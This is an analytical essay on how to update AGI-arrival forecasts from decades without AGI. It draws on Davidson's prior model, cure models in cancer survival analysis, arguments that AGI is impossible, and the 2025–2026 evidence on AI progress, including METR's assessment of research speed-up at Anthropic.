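Davidson's count of computing power stops in 2020, and updating it takes only one new number, the size of the largest training run. Each tenfold increase over GPT-3 adds between 12 and 13 trials. The next table applies the simple version of the clock to several possible sizes for the end of 2026, again starting with 20% on "impossible". The last column leaves out "impossible".

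| Largest run (operations) | Trials since GPT-3 | Weight on "impossible" | Chance of AGI in the next tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{23}$ (no growth) | 0 | 30% | 2.4% |
| $10^{25}$ | 19 | 31% | 2.3% |
| $10^{26}$ | 32 | 32% | 2.2% |
| $10^{27}$ | 44 | 32% | 2.2% |

By this clock, the six years since 2020 could contain as many trials as several decades of calendar time. They still change the conclusions very little, because more than 200 trials had already failed before then.

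The pace of growth matters more for the forecast. Davidson's cautious projection had the largest run costing \$100 million in 2036, with computation at a hundredth of its 2020 price. Such a run would use about $6.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which puts it 42 trials after GPT-3. If developers have already reached that size, they have achieved 16 years of his projected growth in six.

Suppose the largest training run by the end of 2026 uses $10^{26}$ operations. If the size of the largest run then doubles every year, there will be another 38 trials by the end of 2036 and a 6.4% chance of AGI. If it quadruples every year, there will be another 76 trials and a 12% chance. If it grows by only 20% a year, the chance is 1.8%. These figures also exclude the hypothesis that AGI is impossible.

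Davidson's measure counts a trial only when someone sets a new record for the computing used to develop a single AI system, so a year without a record contains no trial, however much AI improves in other ways. He would have preferred to count all the computing used in AI research, but that total is harder to measure and forecast.

### Objections and replies

Nobody can say what the first trial was. If it was the work of 1957, its chance of success was surely zero, but the model makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI to arrive. Davidson accepts that this is unrealistic. But he chose the first-trial probability mainly by asking how likely success was within 50 or 100 years, so the figure for 1957 is a by-product. The version of his model that requires several achievements also removes the high chance of success in the early years.

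Research also builds on earlier research, unlike a series of independent draws. Davidson replies that the results depend on the inputs, and that a different mathematical form with the same assumptions about difficulty and growth would change the chance for 2036 by less than a factor of two, though he calls this argument inconclusive. Even if the argument succeeds, a factor of two is large here. If the annual chance starts at 1 in 300, updating on all 64 years of failure only lowers the chance for 2036 from 5.2% to 4.2%, so the choice of mathematical form could change the estimate more than those years do.

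Davidson says repeatedly that the model's inputs are guesses. The ones that matter most are the first-trial probability and the weights on the clocks. Changing them, along with the start date and the growth forecasts, moves the answer from 1% to 18%. Davidson hoped that someone would test the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, to see whether its probabilities match how often such technologies arrive. Until someone does, the model is better for showing how much a given forecaster should change their probability than for choosing the initial one.

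One academic reviewer objected to expressing so much uncertainty as a single probability. A coin known to be fair and one we know nothing about both get 50%, but we may want to act differently in the two cases. The reviewer also worried about events that would change the odds partway through, such as a government turning against AI research. Davidson agreed that the report probably misses considerations nobody has thought of, and said the simplest version was the place to start.

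His reply includes an example with five equally plausible forecasts, only one of which has AGI coming soon. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far off, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Averaged over the forecasts, investing is worth 0.6, so not investing is the better choice. Someone who wants to minimise their worst possible regret would invest, because they could end up at most 1 worse off than if they hadn't, whereas not investing could leave them 2 worse off.

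Davidson argues that a method that gives AGI 8% need not give similar odds to the philosopher's stone, because alchemy calls for different inputs. People began looking for the stone centuries ago, hardly anyone is working on it now, and the hypothesis that it is impossible should start with much more weight. This reply works, but it also shows that much of the answer depends on judgements the forecaster makes before counting any failures.

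When a critic later described the academic reviews as strongly negative, Davidson disagreed. He said the reviewers had complained about excessive precision and the use of a single probability, and had not said the estimate was too high or too low. His later work instead used an economic model of automation, which pointed to AI that could do all paid mental work by about 2040, far sooner than the 2021 estimates would suggest.

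## Can waiting tell a very slow arrival from no arrival at all?

Someone who believed in 1956 that AGI had a 0.1% chance of arriving each year would have put the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without it at 93%, while someone who believed AGI was impossible would have put it at 100%. These predictions are so close that the wait is only very weak evidence for one belief over the other.

If the yearly chance under the slow hypothesis is $h$, the Bayes factor for "never" against "slow" after $t$ years is

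$$\frac{1}{(1-h)^t}$$

| Yearly chance if slow | Bayes factor for "never" after 70 years | Wait needed for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,600 | 22 years |
| 1% | 2.0 | about 230 years |
| 0.1% | 1.07 | about 2,300 years |
| 0.01% | 1.007 | about 23,000 years |

However long we wait without AGI, some yearly chances of its arrival will be too low to distinguish from zero. A forecaster who started with even odds between "never" and a 0.1% chance each year would now put "never" at about 52%. The number of years without AGI needed to shift the odds toward "never" by a factor of 10 is roughly 2.3 divided by the yearly chance, so a chance one-tenth as large takes ten times as long to tell from zero.

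Telling a very slow arrival from no arrival takes even longer when the rate is unknown. If AGI had a known chance of 1 in 300 each year, it would take about 690 years without AGI to shift the odds towards "never" by a factor of 10. In Davidson's model, with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 and one virtual success, it would take about 2,700. The wait is longer because years without AGI make rates well below 1 in 300 more probable in that model, and those rates are the hardest to tell from zero.

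For many decisions, the difference between a very slow arrival and none doesn't matter. A yearly chance of 0.1% means only a 1% chance of AGI in the next ten years, so someone planning for the 2030s can treat it much like "never". But the same rate gives a 62% chance of AGI by the year 3000.

### How cancer researchers look for a cure

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient is still well ten years after cancer treatment, because the patient may be cured or the cancer may come back later. In 1949 J. W. Boag proposed what statisticians now call a *cure model*, which treats patients as a mixture of cured and uncured. Jakobsen's formula is based on a similar mixture. In *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024) use Boag's records of 121 women with breast cancer to estimate that 30% were cured, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 48%.

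Berkson and Gage (1952), in *Survival Curve for Cancer Patients Following Treatment*, fitted a two-parameter curve to the survival of patients with breast or stomach cancer. Researchers have since applied cure models to the time couples take to conceive and the time before borrowers default, as *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* notes.

The evidence for a cured group is a plateau in the survival curve. In Boag's data the curve levelled off after about 90 months, except for one death at 120.6 months. At 100 months, the woman who died would have looked as cured as the others. The statisticians Amico and Van Keilegom point out that nobody observes an infinite waiting time. A patient who is still well could therefore be cured or uncured.

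Researchers therefore need to follow patients for longer than an uncured patient could take to relapse. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that the data otherwise can't separate cured patients from those who will relapse later. In their example, a leukaemia trial with about seven years of records, the full survival curve ends in a long plateau. If the records stop after one year, the curve is still falling.

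Stopping follow-up too early can bias the results. *Bias in Mean Survival From Fitting Cure Models With Limited Follow-Up* compares early and later analyses of six leukaemia trials. In four, cure models estimated higher average survival in the early analysis than in the later one. One trial showed the reverse, and in the other the estimate hardly changed.

Farewell (1986) asked in the subtitle of *Mixture models in survival analysis* whether such models were "worth the risk". Sy and Taylor (2000), in *Estimation in a Cox Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, cite Farewell's warning against using them indiscriminately. They want long follow-up, large samples and good biological evidence that some patients are cured. Tonsil cancer is a suitable case because radiation can kill every cancer cell, and most or all recurrences happen within a known period.

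AGI is a single case, so it has no survival curve that could level off, and nobody knows how long an eventual success could take. Until AGI arrives, the record shows "no AGI" every year, whether or not it ever will. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues stress that cure models describe the shares of a population and are not a tool for classifying individuals. A doctor can at least apply those shares to a new patient. An AGI forecaster can only look to other ambitious technologies, and for those that haven't arrived yet, it is also unclear whether they are slow or will never arrive.

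AGI is far from meeting the medical standard on one test that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe. The test divides the share of uncured patients expected to be free of the event when the study ends by the same share for all patients. The result should be below 5%. If the three hypotheses in the running example were groups of patients, the result after 70 years would be 62%. It would take about 385 years to fall below 5%, or about 3,900 if the slow rate were 0.1% instead of 1%.

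Even data on thousands of patients can wrongly suggest that some are cured. *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) simulated 5,000 patients whose risk rose and fell in waves. None were cured, and the true survival curve fell to zero. But the simulated study ended during a lull, when the survival curves had levelled off at between 55% and 60%, and the data passed standard tests for a cured group and for sufficient follow-up. When the study continued into the next lull, the plateau was about 25% and the data passed the tests again.

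AI research could also have long quiet periods between bursts of progress, and a quiet period would be weak evidence about what comes after it. Putter and Andersen think a study of finite length can't support a conclusion as strong as "these patients will never relapse." They would rather ask which patients have a low rate of relapse, because they can answer that from the data.

### How much depends on the starting weights

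Since the wait separates "slow" from "never" so poorly, the answer depends mostly on where a forecaster starts. Suppose someone puts half the weight on a yearly chance of exactly zero and spreads the other half evenly over every chance from 0 to 1, as Laplace did. Under the even spread, the probability of $n$ failures in a row is $1/(n+1)$, so

$$P(\text{never} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{\frac12}{\frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac{1}{n+1}} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

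After 70 failures, this is 71/72, or 98.6%.

"Never" gains so much because the alternative, an even spread over yearly chances, puts too much weight on early success. Only a hundredth of its weight is on yearly chances below 1%, the ones that make 70 years of failure unsurprising. Too much weight on early success also makes Laplace's rule too optimistic about AGI. The gain is therefore not near-proof that AGI is impossible.

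Lowering the upper limit of the spread changes the result. Each cell in the next table gives the weight on "never" after 70 years without AGI.

| Yearly chance if AGI is possible | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 100% | 42% | 89% | 98.6% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 10% | 6.7% | 44% | 88% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1% | 1.4% | 13% | 58% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.1% | 1.0% | 10% | 51% |

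Two people could both start with 10% on "never", watch the same 70 years pass without AGI, and end up at 10% and 89% because they disagreed about how soon AGI should have come if it were possible.

A starting weight of exactly zero on "never" can't rise, because Bayes' rule only multiplies it by other numbers. Laplace's even spread has this problem if the forecaster adds no separate weight for "never", because a single point on a continuous scale has zero probability. After 70 years without AGI, it gives a 42% chance of another century without it, but it would still treat AGI as certain to arrive eventually even after a million such years. A forecaster who started this way couldn't accept even a sound proof that AGI was impossible. Davidson's starting weights of 10% and 20% avoid this problem.

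### What "never" can mean

People can mean different things by "never". AGI may be impossible in principle, so that no machine could do what the definition requires. It may be possible but need more resources than people will ever have. Or people may be able to build it but never do so, because of a permanent ban, a collapse of civilisation or a loss of interest.

Whether AGI is "beyond our resources" or only "slow" depends on how far costs fall. If AGI needed the $10^{41}$ operations in Davidson's evolutionary anchor, the training run would be about 300 quadrillion times larger than GPT-3's. Computing might take centuries to become cheap enough for that, or we might never be able to afford it. A ban that lapses after 30 years only delays AGI.

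If the danger is that research will stop, a forecaster can learn from the fact that it hasn't stopped yet. Suppose AGI has a yearly chance $h$ of arriving while research continues, and research has a yearly chance $k$ of ending for good. If both rates are constant and small, then roughly

$$P(\text{never}) = \frac{k}{h+k}$$

With $h$ at 1% and $k$ at 0.1%, the chance that AGI never arrives is about 9%. If $h$ is also 0.1%, that chance rises to 50%. When AGI is very slow to arrive, something else can easily end the search first, and then AGI never arrives.

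If both rates are known, 70 years without AGI don't change these figures, because the absence of AGI makes "never" more likely, the survival of research makes it less likely, and the two effects cancel exactly. So years without AGI raise the probability of this kind of "never" only if they lead the forecaster to lower the estimate of $h$.

Putter and Andersen show what can go wrong when researchers ignore the other ways a wait can end. They reanalysed data on 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants. The disease returned in 154, and another 343 died without a relapse. A cure model that treated those deaths as if the patients had merely left the study estimated that 87% of patients over 30 and 84% of younger patients were cured, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the older patients were dying in remission at about twice the rate of the younger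 ones, so fewer lived long enough to relapse. Similarly, AGI may never arrive for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to build.

Davidson's model separates a very slow arrival from no arrival by counting only years of sustained research. The supplement *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* notes that no further trials would occur if researchers gave up. The supplement also treats continued effort as a mildly hopeful sign, since a field with no prospects would probably not last long. That evidence is weak, because alchemists kept trying for centuries.

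### The arguments about impossibility

If waiting can't settle whether AGI is impossible, the starting weight has to come from other arguments. The main argument that it is possible is the human brain, a physical object with general intelligence. If a computer could reproduce everything relevant that a brain does, a machine could have general intelligence too. The supplement to Davidson's report calls the brain an existence proof, but says that general intelligence might still be impossible in anything non-biological. The brain shows only that general intelligence can exist, and people might never find an affordable way to build it.

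In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Roger Penrose argues that a computer could not reproduce everything a brain does. His argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. If a consistent set of rules for proving statements about whole numbers covers basic arithmetic, and a machine could check the proofs, then there is a true statement that the rules can't prove. Gödel showed how to construct it. A mathematician who knows that the rules are sound can see that the statement is true. Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding goes beyond any such set of rules, and so beyond any computer program. He suspects that it depends on physical processes in the brain that no computer can simulate.

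The usual reply is that the mathematician can see the statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent. If human reasoning follows a large, messy program, nobody may be able to check that program for consistency, and mathematicians do sometimes contradict themselves. Even if Penrose is right, his conclusion may apply only to ordinary computers. In *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, the commenter who was prepared to take Penrose seriously after 50 more years without human-like AI added that Penrose's ideas would still allow a suitably designed quantum computer to imitate a conscious mind.

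Fifty years without AGI, the commenter's deadline, would multiply the odds of "never" by almost 200 relative to a hypothesis that gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year, but by only about 1.6 relative to one that gives it a 1% chance. The deadline makes sense for someone who thinks that AGI, if possible at all, will arrive fairly soon.

A more recent argument concerns resources. In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offered a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that nobody could feasibly build human-like AI by training it on data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She needs to find a program below a certain length that chooses human-like behaviour at least slightly more often than chance. They argue that this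 is *intractable*, meaning that computing time grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic machine could finish.

The proof shows that a solution to Ingenia's problem would also solve another problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. In that problem, someone receives example yes-or-no questions with their answers. Either a short, efficient program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to tell which. If Ingenia had a learning method that always worked, she could run it on the examples and see whether it beat chance.

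Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the flaw to the words "always worked". Ingenia's method needs to work only on human behaviour, but the proof requires it to work on examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Because the proof doesn't use that structure, one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels on photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, and prove that learning to recognise those images is intractable, even though neural networks do it well. The same reasoning would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

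Guerzhoy considers whether pointing to human behaviour that really is unlearnable could repair the proof. People can encrypt messages, for example, and no learning method could predict the result without the secret key. But a system could have general intelligence without being able to guess other people's keys. A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" precisely and allow for learning methods that happen to suit the structure of human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour is feasible.

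A much older result shows that general intractability can mean little in practice. In 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that it is intractable, in the worst case, to decide whether a neural network with just two hidden units and one output can fit a given set of examples. Developers nevertheless train networks with billions of weights. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) explains that the theorem doesn't make every practical case hard. The theorem does show that good weights can exist without any guarantee that training will find them with a reasonable amount of computation, and the same caution applies to the argument from the brain.

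Recent AI results weaken the case for impossibility without refuting every version of it. Van Rooij and colleagues expected the objection that AI already works, and call existing systems "decoys" that don't really capture human thinking. But their proof requires Ingenia's program to do only slightly better than chance, and the language models that Chen and colleagues describe in *Nature* far exceed that on many human tasks. The theorem concerns how difficulty grows with problem size, so success at any one size can't contradict it. Still, models keep learning more of human behaviour, which makes it hard to maintain that this behaviour is as unlearnable as an arbitrary source of examples.

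The same results don't refute Penrose's argument as a claim about logic, but they make it less relevant to AGI. Any kind of mathematical work that an ordinary computer can do doesn't require exotic physics. Neither Davidson's definition of AGI nor the forecasting panel's requires a machine to recognise the truth of a Gödel statement about its own program. To support "never" under those definitions, Penrose's argument would have to identify some ordinary mental task that people can do and no computer can.

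Anyone who accepts the looser definition in the *Nature* commentary should already give "never" zero weight. A reader responding to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which discusses the commentary, objected that the wording casts doubt on opponents instead of letting the argument stand on its own. Under the stricter definitions, "never" is still possible, but anyone defending it now has to say which remaining requirements no machine will meet, and why.

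## How should non-arrival be weighed against progress in AI?

Davidson imagines a person in isolation who has heard nothing since 1956 except how much AI research people do and whether it has produced AGI. Suppose that person comes out in late 2026 and reads *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). They learn that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning \$100 billion a year by July. The 70 years without AGI still count as evidence, but the person now has many other observations that can outweigh them.

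### Adding progress to the formula

Let $E$ be the progress people have observed by time $t$. The forecaster multiplies each weight by one more number, the probability of that progress under the hypothesis, and then rescales so that the weights add up to 1:

$$w_i(t,E) = \frac{w_i\,S_i(t)\,P(E \mid i,\ \text{no AGI by } t)}{\sum_j w_j\,S_j(t)\,P(E \mid j,\ \text{no AGI by } t)}$$

In the running example, ten years without AGI cut the weight on "fast" from 40% to 20%. If the progress in those years was about 2.7 times as likely under "fast" as under the other two hypotheses, it brings the weight back to about 40%. The next table shows the weights after ten years for several values of this ratio.

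| How many times likelier the progress is under "fast" | Fast | Slow | Never | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8% | 59% | 33% | 1.4% |
| 1 (no information) | 20% | 52% | 29% | 2.5% |
| 2.7 | 40% | 39% | 21% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 71% | 18% | 10% | 7.3% |

The longer AGI takes to arrive, the stronger the evidence from progress must be to offset the wait. The factor would have to be about 7 after 20 years and more than 1,000 after 70. These figures assume a 10% chance of AGI every year, which few people in 1956 would have given it.

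The probability of the observed progress under each hypothesis must be conditional on AGI not having arrived. If "fast" is true, futures with rapid progress will often have produced AGI already, so those still without it tend to be ones where progress was slower. A forecaster who forgets this will give "fast" too much credit for good results.

It's also easy to count the same progress several times. Ten benchmark results, each twice as likely under "fast", would multiply the odds of "fast" by 1,024 if they were independent. They aren't, because one better model can raise all ten scores at once.

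Progress can even speed up and still count as evidence against "fast". In August 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) looked at the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. It had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. But Greenblatt had taken seriously some arguments that it would grow much faster, reaching about eight hours by August, and it hadn't. Greenblatt concluded that AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely than it had seemed.

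### How forecasts moved

In 2020, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away. By February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The median wait had shrunk from about 50 years to seven, even though AGI had not arrived. If forecasters in 2020 had expected the same chance of AGI each year, and had since learned only that it had not arrived, their median date would have moved from about 2070 to 2076 or later.

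The running example shows roughly how much evidence such a shift requires. With only the 10% ("fast") and 1% hypotheses, a median wait of 50 years implies a weight of about 18% on "fast", and a median wait of seven years implies about 95%. For the weight to rise from 18% to 95% despite six years without AGI, the progress in AI over those years would have to be more than 150 times as likely under "fast" as under the 1% hypothesis. The real shift probably required less evidence, since a forecaster may also have come to think that the yearly chance itself is rising as research speeds up.

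The Metaculus median has moved in both directions. It was 2031 in December 2024 and rose by two years over the next 14 months. The people answering also changed over time, and nearly 2,000 have now responded, so the series doesn't track one person's changing views. It also can't be used to judge whether the forecasters were right to move so far.

Todd offers a partial check by comparing forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The table includes two benchmarks of hard problems, FrontierMath for mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro for programming.

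| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | \$90 billion a year by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | \$100 billion by July 2026 |
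| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | Hundreds of important problems solved by October 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and what they promised in six months mostly arrived within six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts had assumed that progress might return to its slower pace from before 2024, but it didn't.

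*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about two years, predicted a little more progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, and they raised that to about 75% in July. Todd's overall estimate is 70–90%. The record is therefore strong evidence against hypotheses that made these results unlikely before 2030, but somewhat weaker evidence for the very fastest hypotheses.

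Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Their errors were mainly about steps on the way to AGI. How far an error about one step should move a forecaster's AGI date depends on what they think remains after that step.

### METR's estimate and the November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecasts. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would value above its whole staff of software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that time horizons were doubling faster than the group had thought. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, then gave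 a 50% chance of a *superhuman AI researcher* before 2029. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

On November 5 the evaluation group METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff had spent 11 weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

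Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Outsiders can't fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

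Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the assessment implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. This was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now thought that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

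Such a large speed-up by November was very unlikely under their August model. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the chance was less than 4%. Suppose a forecaster had put 10% on a rival hypothesis under which the speed-up had a 40% chance, and the other 90% on hypotheses under which it had a 4% chance. Seeing the speed-up would raise the rival's weight from 10% to about 53%.

Lifland and colleagues did something similar with simulations. They used their old model to generate many possible courses of AI progress and discarded those that didn't match METR's estimate. The median date for the superhuman researcher in the remaining runs was February 2027. The dates moved later when they also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because this ruled out many runs in which the speed-up was growing fastest. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

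The method is sound if the old model was right and the world followed one of its less likely courses. It's less reliable if the model was wrong, because the surviving runs may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues treat the surprise as a sign that the model needs fixing, but had not settled on an explanation.

Outside evidence can outweigh a forecast based on waiting, as Davidson's later response to the METR report illustrates. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) calls the report a strong reason to expect shorter timelines, because AI is already speeding up AI research more than he had realised and is also improving faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also thinks many people were correcting for earlier evidence they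 had ignored. METR's confirmation should have mattered less to anyone who had already taken the labs' own reports into account.

Tadepalli (2026) at first endorsed METR's findings, but gave a more sceptical reply in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. METR did not rule this out as a cause of the acceleration, and was confident only that growth in *training* computation didn't explain it. In the model Tadepalli uses, twice the expected computing power for experiments would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

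In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher would give up only 40% of headcount to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers from this a gain of about 1.3 times, though that excludes any gain from GPT-5.2 itself.

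Tadepalli's other main objection is that Anthropic's speed-up may not help distinguish some long timelines from short ones. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but expect it to get stuck on other work, for instance because data is hard to collect. If they expected the speed-up as much as anyone else did, it has a Bayes factor of 1 between "AI research only" and "everything else soon after", so it favors neither.

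### Is the remaining part harder?

High test scores without AGI could mean that AGI is close, or that the tests leave out the hard part. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they think most tests of that automation measure only verifiable tasks.

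Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave each research question from two unpublished papers to an AI agent, with six days and \$3,000 in credits for running the model. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

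The agents' judgement was the main problem. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and when automated reviews criticised the work, they added caveats instead of changing course. Both finished with more than half of the credits unspent. A second model with different software made nearly all the same mistakes. But there were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the replies to their questions. The agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models have since overtaken.

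Success on one kind of task may change the forecast very little, as the model of AGI as two separate achievements shows. After a long wait, learning that researchers have met one of the goals barely raises the yearly chance of AGI, because the forecaster already thought this likely and decades of attempts at the other goal have failed. The news would matter far more if the goals were related, so that meeting the first made the second look easier.

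High benchmark scores can also make the continued absence of AGI stronger evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two views. On the first, the skills that benchmarks measure soon carry over to other work, and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within two years of very high scores. On the second, they don't, and the chance is 5%. Two years of high scores without AGI would lower the probability of the first view from 50% to about 34%. But FrontierMath scores reached 94% only in September 2026, and three months without AGI would lower it to just 48% at the same rates. For now, the case for the second view depends more on tests such as Kirgis and colleagues' than on the time that has passed without AGI.

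AI's recent progress in mathematics doesn't settle the matter either. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and finding something new, and AI did the latter years before most researchers predicted. That weakens any claim that AI can only repeat what people have done. But others can check a proof, so success in mathematics is compatible with a large gap between verifiable and open-ended work.

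Repeating the open-ended tests would better distinguish between the two readings. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Suppose one person thinks the gap is closing and gives a 60% chance that reviewers will accept at least one of the next papers, while another thinks it is widening and gives 15%. At least one acceptance would multiply the odds on the first view by four, and another round of rejections would roughly halve them.

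It would also help to know whether other developers show the same acceleration as Anthropic, and whether it persists after accounting for growth in the computing power used for experiments. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives but other professions remain beyond AI for years, that would favour Tadepalli's sceptics. Rapid gains in law or management, where nobody can quickly check the quality of a decision, would count against the sceptics.

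Other observations are less useful than they look. Kapoor and colleagues expect organisations to change slowly even if AI becomes very capable, so little change in the labour market is likely whether or not it does. A score that stops rising near the top of a test also doesn't show that progress has stalled. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

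### Years of deliberate pause

If governments or AI companies stop work on AGI for safety reasons, the years of the pause provide no evidence about how hard AGI is. Under every hypothesis, AGI has no chance of arriving during the pause, so the weights don't change. In the running example, ten years without AGI reduce the weight on "fast" to 20%, but if researchers had paused for four of those years, only six would count and the weight would be 27%. If work continued at half the normal pace, eight years would count as about four.

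The arrival date still moves later, as Mowshowitz notes of any agreement to limit the pace. This matters for the AI Futures Project's forecast, which applies only if there is no substantial slowdown. If one begins in early 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears that year, the forecast will not have failed.

A forecaster can use a condition like this as an excuse never to lower the weight on "fast", because almost any year will contain some delayed release or new regulation that could be called a slowdown. Forecasters therefore need to decide in advance what would count as one. The reason work stopped also matters, since a company might abandon a project because of poor results and say it did so out of caution.

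A decision to pause AI development is mild evidence for "fast" if governments are more likely to act when AGI looks close. Lifland and colleagues, for example, want the industry to pause because they think superhuman AI researchers are near. The years without AGI that follow such a decision are not evidence against "fast".

### If AGI would leave no observers

Some people think AGI could kill everyone. If it did, nobody would be left to look back on its arrival, so anyone who asks whether AGI has arrived would find that it hasn't. Can they learn anything from its absence?

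Cirkovic, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) described this problem for disasters such as asteroid impacts and called it an *anthropic shadow*. They argued that the historical record makes the worst disasters look rarer than they are, because observers can exist only where no such disaster has wiped out their ancestors.

For AGI, let $q$ be the chance that its arrival kills everyone soon afterwards. Someone who accepts the argument would replace the survival probability $S_i(t)$ in the updating formula with the chance of seeing no AGI, given that anyone is alive to look:

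$$\frac{S_i(t)}{S_i(t) + (1-q)\,\bigl(1-S_i(t)\bigr)}$$

If $q$ is 1, this equals 1 under every hypothesis, so the wait carries no information. In the running example, "fast" would stay at 40% after ten years. The effect is much smaller if AGI might leave survivors. With $q$ at 50%, "fast" would fall to 26%, and with $q$ at 10% it would fall to 21%, close to the ordinary 20%.

One reply is that survival is evidence too. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because many expert marksmen all miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but it would be strange to conclude that the misses need no explanation. They are far more likely if the marksmen meant to miss. Similarly, if AGI is both deadly and easy to build, people were unlikely to survive this long, so their survival is evidence against AGI being both.

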